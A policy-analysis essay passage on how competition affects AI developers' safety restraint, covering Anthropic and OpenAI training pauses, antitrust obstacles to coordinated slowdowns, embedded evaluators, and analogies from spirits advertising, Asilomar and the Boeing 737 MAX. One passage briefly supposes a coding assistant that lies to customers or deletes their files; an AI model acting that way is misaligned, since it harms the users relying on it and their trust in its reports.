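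Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic pulls its rivals into two races, one for better safety practices and one for superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". He agrees that the company sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing, but not always.

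### Whether the research threshold bound Anthropic

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Pretraining was due to start that month, so the promises in Appendix A of its safety policy may already have applied.

Those promises require a delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its close competitors are careful. Amodei's own description of the race makes a clear lead hard to establish. OpenAI reported in September that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It also reported strong progress toward building an automated researcher by March 2028.

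Pachocki's essay is evidence that not all competitors are careful enough, since he doubts that any company, including his own, has made enough progress on alignment and monitoring.

So the 10 November statement probably did not trigger either promise to delay. Anthropic knows more about its models than outsiders do, but it cited neither the threshold nor Appendix A in the passage announcing the training delay. It appears to have done more than its policy required. That reflects well on the decision but not on the policy, because a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it chooses.

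### Slowing down together

In July more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading AI companies signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios reported that the signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. In June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism.

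The events of the following months both support and complicate the petition's argument. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of its work on its own, so competition did not make restraint impossible. But each stopped for only weeks and protected the products it was already selling. The record contains no evidence of whether either company would accept a longer halt while rivals continued.

At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. On 30 November, hours after Amodei's essay appeared, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and that a company be required to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI argued that without shared rules, cautious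 companies would be left behind.

The proposal would measure progress by perplexity, a text-prediction score. A common score would make limits easier to compare, but perplexity measures only ability. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 because of how the model behaved, so companies would also need an agreed way to judge safeguards, which is much harder. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Landymore was less patient and compared Altman's worrying about the speed of AI to a satirical headline. Pachocki had suggested the perplexity measure the week before, so the proposal was not simply a hurried reply to Amodei.

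American competition law makes any such agreement risky, because rivals generally may not agree to restrict what they sell, and a joint delay would do that. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. The companies' conduct gives this allegation little support. OpenAI paused in July and September, Anthropic said in August that it did not need to pause, and the two companies kept launching competing products. The suit may still discourage executives from discussing safety with rivals, or even from publicly praising a rival's restraint.

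Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, collected experts' views. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could give companies cover for ordinary collusion, such as agreeing to delay cheaper products. Guidance would carry less of that risk, but it might not protect a company from private lawsuits like the subscribers'. A law requiring every developer to meet the same standard would avoid the problem, since companies would not need to agree among themselves. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield made a similar case for regulation after the GPT-6.1 cancellation, complaining that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see".

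### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators with access to internal data could check some claims that the public cannot. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, an arrangement it described in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Amodei wants legislation to require such access, and he notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

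OpenAI followed in mid-November, after both of its pauses had ended, with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An evaluator inside Anthropic could learn from company records, without difficult scientific judgements, when the company had scheduled pretraining, how it used its chips during the delay, and whether it finished the promised improvements before work began. Publishing the answers would be harder. When METR assessed the pace of AI research at Anthropic in November, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A detailed account of a training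 delay would contain much the same information, including the schedule, the available computing power and the state of the next model.

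## Spirits advertising, recombinant DNA and the Boeing 737 MAX

AI release norms are less than eight years old, counting from GPT-2. American distillers followed a voluntary code that kept their advertising off the radio for 60 years, until 1996. That code, the safety rules for early genetic engineering and the development of the Boeing 737 MAX show how competition affects restraint in industries where the outcome is already known.

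### The distillers' code

Three years after the end of Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, distillers promised not to advertise on radio. They extended the promise to television in 1948. The Cato Institute's *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads* (1998) calls the promise a concession to people angered by repeal. That explanation is plausible, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads* found no documented history of why the industry made it. Brewers and winemakers, who faced less hostility, made no such promise.

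The code was easy to police because a distiller can't advertise on television in secret. It probably also saved money, since each company could stay off the air without losing sales to another distiller, and it gave politicians less reason to pass a law. The code survived a small breach. Domecq Importers had advertised a brandy on Spanish-language television over the years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey*, but this caused less controversy than Seagram's later advertisements, and the large distillers did not follow.

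But the code did not restrain beer and wine. Annual US spirits sales fell from about 200 million cases in 1979 to 135 million in 1996, while sales of beer and wine rose by 5%. Between 1970 and 1995, spirits' share of the alcohol market dropped from 44% to 29%, and beer's rose from 45% to 59%. Health concerns and stricter drink-driving laws explain some of this, but the distillers could see that their main competitors were using a medium they had given up.

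Seagram, one of the largest distillers, planned its break with the code in a 27-page memorandum in the autumn of 1995. Its marketing executives had evidence that television advertising had raised sales of products such as cameras and nicotine patches and taken customers from competitors. They decided to start quietly on cable and local stations instead of announcing a change of policy. Seagram ran a whiskey advertisement on a cable channel in March 1996 and on a Texas station in June. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1996), the company complained that the code penalised spirits because beer and wine faced no restrictions.

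By October another large distiller was preparing to follow, and most members of the trade association reportedly wanted to end the code. On 7 November the association's policy board, whose eight members represented about 90% of the spirits sold in the country, voted unanimously to drop the code. According to the Associated Press' *Liquor Industry Falls Off Wagon*, the industry said, as Seagram had, that it wanted the freedom brewers and winemakers already had.

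A unanimous vote within eight months suggests that the norm was already weak when Seagram broke it. The other distillers had the same falling sales, and they could see what happened to Seagram when it broke ranks first. President Clinton criticised it, and a congressman proposed turning the code into law, but his bill stalled. The Supreme Court had also made such a law harder to defend in May 1996, when it struck down Rhode Island's ban on advertising liquor prices. Seagram had made its plan before that ruling, so the ruling can't explain the first breach, but it reduced the risk for the companies that followed. In repeated-game terms, the gain from breaking the code had been growing for years while the expected loss shrank, and Seagram's advertisements affected only when the code broke down.

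The national television networks held out much longer. ABC, CBS and Fox refused spirits advertisements as soon as the distillers dropped the code. NBC left the choice to its stations but advised against accepting them. Some large radio groups also refused the advertisements, even though they had already run them without listener complaints.

The networks had a good commercial reason to refuse spirits advertising. Brewers spent $626 million on television advertising in 1995, while distillers spent $87.8 million on all their publicity in the first half of 1996. At that rate, even if the distillers had moved every dollar to television, they would have brought in less than 30% of what the brewers were paying each year. According to Radio World, broadcasters feared that a public backlash might lead Congress to ban all alcohol advertising, so accepting spirits could have cost them their beer advertising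 revenue.

Local stations were less cautious. By April 1998 Seagram's advertisements had appeared in 51 television markets and 119 radio markets, the Los Angeles Times (1998) reported. NBC became the first network to give in when it aired a vodka advertisement during *Saturday Night Live* in December 2001. Members of Congress accused it of profiteering, and in March 2002 it abandoned its plan to carry spirits advertising, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The networks' refusal therefore survived a defection, unlike the distillers' code. NBC had faced a quick and credible threat to its existing income, although the government had shown little ability to carry it out. In 1997 the Federal Communications Commission had split two to two on whether to investigate spirits advertising.

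The distillers' position most resembles OpenAI's in the summer of 2022, when it kept a waiting list for DALL·E 2 while Midjourney and Stability AI, which had made no such promise, opened their image generators to everyone. One group of sellers struggles to maintain restraint when customers can get a substitute from another. The main difference is that anyone with a television could see a distiller break the code, while a developer can shorten its safety tests without outsiders noticing. Cloud companies could in principle refuse to host untested models, as the networks refused spirits ads, but the largest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also develop or finance models.

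### Asilomar and the insulin race

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often so that bacteria will copy a gene. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other spliced in DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours. The committee feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread, and nobody knew how likely that was.

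About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975, about seven months into a voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA research. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a disorderly last morning on which they agreed to resume work under safeguards, with only four or five hands raised against the final statement. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such research, adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal money. Full guidelines followed in 1976.

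The guidelines required stronger precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous. The strictest category, P4, required a sealed laboratory, and few existed. Scientists also had to use weakened bacteria and approved plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry a gene into a bacterium.

Meanwhile the work was becoming valuable. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause its own scientists had called for. Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors, co-founded Genentech in April 1976. Insulin was an obvious first product, because people with diabetes then depended on animal insulin, which often caused allergic reactions. Genentech raced against Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard and a team under Howard Goodman and William Rutter at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where Boyer also worked.

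The UCSF team got the rat insulin gene first, but it broke the rules on the way.

| Date in 1977 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 January | Axel Ullrich, a junior researcher, starts cloning experiments with the plasmid pBR322 |
| 4 February or 1 March | The team learns that the NIH has not certified pBR322 |
| 19 March | Ullrich destroys the bacteria |
| 18 April | The NIH certifies another plasmid, pMB9 |
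| 23 April | The team starts again with pMB9 |
| 23 May | Rutter and Goodman announce their success to the press |
| 6 July | The NIH certifies pBR322 |
| October | The breach becomes public |

The first mistake looks innocent, because Ullrich confused an NIH committee's approval of pBR322 in January with the director's certification, which was still required. The team's next actions are harder to excuse, and accounts differ on when its members learned of the problem. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, gives the date as 1 March. The university's biosafety committee said some of them had heard on 4 February that the plasmid lacked certification, and found "no satisfactory explanation" for their continuing. A lawyer read out that finding in court years later, as recorded in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana's *Transcript of Proceedings at Trial* (1995).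 Ullrich testified that he could not remember the February meeting. A memorandum by Goodman and Rutter had argued that the team could keep analysing the cloned DNA because any danger lay elsewhere.

Competition is a likely but unproven reason for carrying on. An observer who studied Boyer's laboratory described an intense race among the young scientists, to whom "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules" (*Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). The remark is about Boyer's laboratory, not Goodman's, but the two neighbouring laboratories worked closely together and wanted the same gene.

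The breach probably endangered nobody. Cook-Deegan describes pMB9, the plasmid the team then used legally, as technically inferior to pBR322 and less safe. So the rule delayed the researchers by about three months and left them with a slightly worse safeguard. Scientists who see such results can easily decide that a rule is a formality, which makes them more likely to ignore it when it matters.

Rutter had discussed the problem with the NIH's deputy director in March, but neither he nor Goodman mentioned it at their press conference. Rumours spread, reporters started asking questions and the university investigated. According to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977), scientists in the field also questioned the group's "surprising speed", since a Harvard group was taking considerably longer over similar experiments. Competitors are good at detecting this kind of breach because they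 know how long the work should take.

The breach embarrassed UCSF, and at a Senate hearing that November, senators questioned Rutter and Boyer about the events step by step. Congress was already considering regulation. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reported with alarm that one bill, by Senator Edward Kennedy, would license laboratories, send inspectors and fine scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation. Cook-Deegan counts sixteen bills over several years, and none became law.

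The university did not lose its patents over the breach either. It sued the drug company Eli Lilly in 1990 for infringing two insulin patents. The trial judge found that the team had used pBR322 in examples that named pMB9, and ruled one patent unenforceable partly because of this and the broken guidelines. On appeal, *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (Lourie, 1997) reversed that ruling because a patent examiner would not have cared whether the scientists had followed NIH rules. The university still lost the case on other grounds.

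Experiments with the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory. Boyer did not want to work in one, so his company, Genentech, paid chemists to build an artificial gene. The guidelines mainly addressed unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA, which an artificial gene does not contain, so Genentech avoided both the restrictions and most of the supposed danger. It produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978 and signed a contract with Eli Lilly. Gilbert's group accepted the restrictions and worked in a P4 laboratory in Britain, but managed to clone only rat genes there.

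The rules held mostly because scientists needed the NIH's money. They also feared that Congress would impose something worse, and Genentech's success showed that a company could win without breaking the rules. It also helped that the NIH began to relax the guidelines in late 1978, once research had made the dangers look smaller, so scientists had to put up with the strictest version for only about two years. The rules may have been broken more often than is known, since this breach came out through rumour and others may never have come out. Everett Mendelsohn, a historian of science at Harvard, told the Crimson that preventing a breach there depended "totally" on scientists regulating themselves.

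OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is the nearest AI parallel. In both cases, people racing against competitors interpreted an unclear rule in their own favor, and it was left to outsiders to object. But most of the biologists depended on a single public funder that could withdraw their funding. The leading AI developers get their money from investors and customers, as Genentech did, and the largest gap in the NIH's rules was privately funded work.

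### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's experience is a warning against expecting too much from law. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing was still considering whether to design an entirely new aircraft when American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus in July 2011, half of them A320neos. Boeing dropped the new design and offered American a 737 with new engines. Its board approved that aircraft, the 737 MAX, at the end of August.

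The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the aircraft's nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. In its final form, MCAS could act on a reading from a single sensor, move the tail surface much further than first planned, and do so repeatedly. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

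The final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, published in September 2020, gives the fullest account of commercial pressure. Boeing had promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need simulator training for the MAX. Its contract with Southwest Airlines provided for a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. According to a note from a 2013 meeting, describing MCAS as a new function might require more certification work and training, so employees proposed presenting it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS.

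In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and he judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. In 2017, the company discovered that an alert meant to show when two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the MAX fleet, but it put off the repair until a software update planned for 2020.

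Cost influenced these decisions more clearly than haste did. The committee also found schedule pressure. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a manager at the 737 factory, urged Boeing to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes, but Boeing kept the line running. Investigators have not linked the factory's problems to the crashes, whereas training costs directly affected what pilots knew about MCAS.

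The House report warrants some caution because the committee's Democratic majority wrote it. Indonesia's investigators, who had no such political interest, also criticised the reliance on one sensor and the lack of information for pilots. But they found other causes of the Lion Air crash, including a miscalibrated sensor and poor maintenance records. A panel appointed by the US transportation secretary considered the certification system sound overall. Boeing denied putting profit ahead of safety.

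All this happened under a regulator with far more power than any AI agency has. Boeing could not sell the MAX until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it. But the FAA let Boeing employees carry out much of the review on its behalf, and in a 2016 company survey 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge it properly. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a repair, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

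The punishment came late but was severe. The United States grounded the MAX for 20 months. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Most of that money was compensation, and only $243.6 million was a criminal fine. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots, the only person prosecuted. Congress also tightened the FAA's control over company employees who do the agency's work. The prospect of such punishment had not deterred Boeing in 2013, perhaps because its managers did not expect a crash.

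AI developers have a similar incentive to call a new product a modest update. Boeing saved time and training costs by treating the MAX as another 737, and OpenAI avoided writing a system card by saying GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. California's SB 53 lets developers do the same, because each developer decides what counts as a substantial modification. The main difference is that aircraft failures are easier to investigate. A crash leaves wreckage and flight recorders, and public investigators can demand the company's documents, which is how outsiders learned about the 2012 simulator test. When a model contributes to harm, people may not notice the connection, and no permanent body is responsible for investigating.

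## What studies of other markets measure when competition rises

Economists have tried to measure how large the effect of competition usually is by comparing sellers that face many rivals with sellers that face few, in markets with thousands of similar decisions. Histories such as those of the distillers' code and the 737 MAX can't show this, because too much else happened at the same time. In the economists' comparisons, more competition was associated with worse work in credit rating, vehicle inspection and structural biology, but with fewer deaths in English hospitals.

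### Checkers whose clients want a good result

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale from AAA, the safest, down to D, for default. The borrower pays for the rating, and investors use it for free. Investors want an accurate rating, but the borrower wants a high one because it makes borrowing cheaper.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the credit rating business. Then a rival agency, Fitch, increased its share of the ratings in a typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries to test whether Moody's and Standard & Poor's behaved differently where Fitch had gained more market share.

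Ratings became more generous as Fitch's share grew. When its share rose by 14 percentage points (one standard deviation), about one company in five received a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time and allowed for changes in its finances, the figure fell to one in nine and the statistical evidence was weaker. For individual bonds, it was about one in 17.

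The inflated ratings also separated safe borrowers from risky ones less well, which makes the inflation matter more. Where Fitch had 13% of the market, companies with low ("speculative") ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with high ("investment-grade") ratings. Where Fitch had 31%, they were only 2.2 times as likely. This looks like a much larger effect than the change in rating levels, but it is based on fewer than 200 defaults.

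Becker and Milbourn think reputation is the most likely explanation. An honest low rating annoys a client today but protects the agency's business in later years. If a new competitor will take part of that business anyway, the agency has less to protect. In the repeated game described earlier, this lowers L, the loss that follows from breaking a norm, even if the immediate temptation does not increase.

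Fitch's share did not vary at random across industries, so something else may have driven both its growth and the higher ratings. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's share and an industry's borrowing or profits, and company accounts predicted defaults just as well where Fitch was strong. However, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, tried to control for hidden factors and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Evidence on government debt is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that the two older agencies' ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, another competitor, did.

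Vehicle inspection provides clearer evidence. New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages earn far more from repairs and servicing, so they want drivers to come back. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (*Customer-Driven Misconduct*, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. For each station, they counted the other stations within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and controlled for the cars' make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood.

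One extra rival raised a station's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Since about 7% of cars failed, a station with one more rival passed about one more in every 100 cars that it should have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and later ones had less. Bennett and colleagues also cite earlier estimates from California, Mexico and New York that stations fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. Cheating was therefore already common, and each additional rival increased it only slightly.

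The researchers never saw a mechanic cheat. They inferred it from which stations and cars the effect appeared in:

- Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. They had no customers to lose.
- Luxury cars showed no clear effect either, and their owners were less likely to switch stations.
- The effect was strong for cars from before the 2001 model year and almost absent for newer ones. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before a test, and the rules made this trick easier with the older cars.

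New stations responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established stations did, although the new ones were stricter than average when they had no rivals nearby. Most stations that closed had been testing for less than two years, so a newcomer had little reason to protect a long-term reputation, which corresponds to a low δ in the repeated game.

Bennett and colleagues say they can't prove that competition caused the leniency, because garages choose where to open. If it did, even an effect of one in 100 could do considerable damage. It implies about 39,000 extra passes over the four years, and each car passed this way might emit 20 times as much as an average one, because a few very dirty cars produce much of the pollution. The leniency occurred even though the state enforced the law. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

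Carmakers taking emissions tests seem to respond to competition in the same way. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that compared manufacturers' emissions on the road with the limits they had to meet. The study linked fiercer competition, measured partly by how many similar models a buyer could choose from, to more cheating.

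### Scientists who fear being second

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the team that publishes a shape first gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that papers by teams that lost such a race received 21% fewer citations. The loss in citations is moderate, but scientists fear losing the race enough to change how they work.

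In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) model scientists who improve a protein structure by working on it longer but risk another team publishing first. Important proteins attract more teams, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important projects and produce their lowest-quality work on them.

To test this, they needed to know how promising a project looked before anyone had finished it. They used a statistical model to predict how many citations each protein structure would attract in its first three years. The model used what scientists already knew about the protein, including its type, the organism and gene it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They called the prediction the project's "potential". It accounted for only about 18% of the variation in actual citations, but it reflected what a scientist could reasonably have expected.

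Quality is unusually easy to measure in this field because the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where scientists deposit protein structures, scores each one by the same methods. Hill and Stein combined three scores. The first, resolution, is similar to sharpness in a photograph. The second, R-free, measures how well a model of the protein fits about 10% of the experimental data, which scientists set aside while building the model. The third counts places where the model's protein chain bends at angles that are rare in real proteins. None of the scores depends on how important the protein is, and scientists can't manipulate them.

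Hill and Stein also used the archive's dates to measure speed and rivalry. They measured speed as the time from collecting the experimental data to depositing the finished structure. They counted a project as a race if another team had already deposited a structure of a nearly identical protein when the winner's structure was released.

They compared projects near the top of the range of potential (the 90th percentile) with projects near the bottom (the 10th).

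| Measure | High-potential projects compared with low-potential ones |
|---|---|
| Chance of a race | About 10%, compared with 6% |
| Time to finish | More than two months shorter |
| Quality | About 0.7 standard deviations lower |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.7 standard deviations would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile. This is the largest effect in any of these studies, but it comes from comparing very different projects, not from adding a single rival.

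Adjusting for the size of the molecule, since important proteins may be harder to solve, barely changed the result. Comparing projects by the same lead scientist reduced the quality gap to about 0.5 standard deviations, and the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that the work was worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that haste caused it. The archive also doesn't record how long a team spent growing protein crystals, which is often the slowest step.

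Hill and Stein's best answer to the objection is a comparison with publicly funded scientists whose job is to add protein structures to the archive. These scientists publish only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists, so they have less reason to race. The link between a protein's potential and a poor-quality structure was weaker in their work. In a separate experiment, scientists in several fields said they would work faster and make fewer checks if they believed a project was highly competitive.

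Later teams corrected most of the poor structures. But improving a structure usually means repeating the whole experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion.

### Hospitals that improved

Until 2006, local public agencies in England bargained with hospitals over price and quantity, and doctors referred patients to whichever hospitals were available. NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes* explains that the government then required that patients have a choice of five hospitals and paid hospitals a fixed price per treatment. Hospitals could no longer offer discounts to attract more patients.

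The new rules applied everywhere but could create real competition only where patients had several hospitals within reach. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010), in *Death by Market Power*, used this difference to measure the effect of competition. Their data covered 162 hospitals with about 11 million discharges a year in total. Where competition was more feasible, patients were less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

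The main weakness is that places with several hospitals are mostly cities, which may have been improving for other reasons. The reform also introduced choice and fixed prices together, so it can't show what either would have done alone.

An earlier English experiment suggests that the combination matters. In the 1990s the government encouraged hospitals to compete for the organisations that paid for care, rather than for patients. Burgess, Gossage and Propper, in *Competition and Quality*, examined deaths after treatment for heart attacks and found that quality appeared to be worse where competition was stronger. Propper worked on both studies, so the researchers' outlook is unlikely to explain the opposite results. A payer negotiating with hospitals can compare prices more easily than death rates, so a hospital under pressure to lower its prices may save money on aspects of care that the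 payer doesn't monitor.

### Why the results differ

New York fixed the price of emissions tests and competition still made them worse, so fixed prices can't be the whole explanation. When sellers can't compete on price, they compete by giving customers more of whatever the customers want, which is survival for a hospital patient but a passing certificate for a driver whose car pollutes too much.

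| Market | Whom the provider has to please | Who suffers from poor work | Price | Quality when competition rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings | The borrower | Investors | Set by the agencies | Fell, though a later study disputes this |
| Emissions tests | The driver | Anyone breathing the air | Fixed by the state | Fell slightly |
| Protein structures | Journals and colleagues, who reward being first | Scientists who use the structure later | None | Fell |
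| English hospitals after 2006 | The patient | The patient | Fixed by the state | Rose |

The hospital market was the only one in which the person choosing the provider also suffered from bad work. Stock-market analysts fit this pattern too. Becker and Milbourn mention research in which competition improved analysts' work, and they point out that the investors who use the advice indirectly pay for it. Analysts' short-term forecasts also soon prove right or wrong, whereas a rating agency may rate a bond 10 or 20 years before the borrower has to repay it. A careless agency can therefore profit for a long time before anyone notices.

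Being able to see quality is useful only if quality affects the reward. The Protein Data Bank has required a quality report on X-ray structures since 2013, and any specialist can read one, yet scientists still have a strong reason to publish first. Patients know less about hospital medicine than a biologist knows about proteins, but they and their doctors can learn a hospital's reputation, and since 2006 they have been able to act on it.

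### A code without penalties

When competition pushes sellers towards poor work, an industry might try to restrain itself with a voluntary code. Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's environmental programme, is a useful test of such codes because for years it had no penalties or outside checks. The industry's trade association started it in 1989 in response to the public's low opinion of chemical companies.

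*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared chemical companies that had joined the industry's code with companies that had not. The whole industry was becoming cleaner, so progress among members alone would not have shown that the code worked. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King and Lenox found no sign that members improved faster than the other companies, and they concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

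Companies chose whether to join, which makes the result harder to interpret. Those with the worst reputations had the most to gain from membership, so members might have done even worse without the programme. But this possibility also counts against the code, since a programme that can't expel careless members lets them benefit from its reputation. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds that the whole industry often suffers when it fails to regulate itself, which tempts each company to leave the effort to others.

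The industry came close to conceding the main criticism in 2002, when it replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification.

King and Lenox's study suggests that signing a code is weak evidence of better conduct. The same doubt applies to the leading AI companies' high scores on the White House pledges. The study did not measure competition, so it can't show whether rivalry weakens a code.

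### How far AI developers fit

AI developers have to please their customers, and what customers want depends on the kind of risk. A business that buys a coding assistant suffers directly if the assistant lies or deletes its files. This resembles the hospital market, so competition should encourage developers to fix such faults. OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with this. If a model helps a stranger make a weapon, the victims are mostly people who never bought it, while the filters that prevent this irritate paying customers. This case is much more like emissions testing, so competition should weaken the safeguards.

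Testing before release checks both reliability for customers and rare harms to outsiders. The studies suggest that a company under pressure will protect the first kind of testing and cut the second, rather than reduce all testing. Google relaxed its fairness standard for Bard but not its child-safety standard, which only partly fits this pattern and suggests that fear of bad publicity can partly substitute for pressure from demanding customers.

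Buyers can compare models' abilities and prices within hours of a launch, but they can't easily judge how well a company tested for dangerous behaviour. Developers also compete on price, so the market lacks the fixed prices that may have helped English hospitals. Fixing prices would be a poor remedy, though, because it would encourage developers to compete even harder on speed and ability.

Credit rating agencies and inspection garages compete for the clients who pay them. AI developers do most of their own testing, so the pressure on their testers comes from managers who want to launch, not from rivals who might take the work. Outside evaluators such as METR depend on developers for access, but there is not yet much of a market in which developers can shop for a lenient evaluator. If the law or customers began to require a certificate from an evaluator of the developer's choice, the findings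 on ratings and garages would apply directly. A regulator could reduce the pressure to be lenient by assigning evaluators itself or paying them from a common fund.

Structural biology is the closest match for the race between AI developers. Scientists rush because the first to publish gets most of the credit, and the most valuable projects attract the most rivals. By the same reasoning, developers would test their most important models least adequately. The comparison fails when it comes to correcting mistakes, because another team can replace a poor protein structure for $120,000, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

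None of these studies measures a competitive shock. Fitch took about a decade to win its share of the market, and Bennett and colleagues compared stations with different numbers of neighbours over four years. The English reform had a definite date, but it changed the rules for every hospital rather than giving one a sudden lead. The scientists Hill and Stein studied usually can't see how far their rivals have got, whereas a launch such as ChatGPT's shows every other developer how far a rival has got.

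A sudden shock could have a larger effect than lasting competition, because responding quickly gains a developer the most in the first weeks. It could also have a smaller effect, because a developer surprised by a rival's launch may already have booked its testers and written most of its system card, whereas garages had years to learn which tricks worked. The effect may also fade. If DeepSeek's success affected OpenAI's system cards in early 2025, that effect seems to have faded within a month. The shorter testing that outsiders described later that year looks more like a result of the lasting pressure that these studies measure.

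The effect sizes do not apply to AI either. Researchers could count inflated credit ratings because borrowers later defaulted or repaid, and false passes because New York recorded 28 million tests in the same format. Leading AI developers release perhaps a few dozen important models a year, each company tests them in its own way, and the catastrophes that the most important tests are meant to prevent have not happened.
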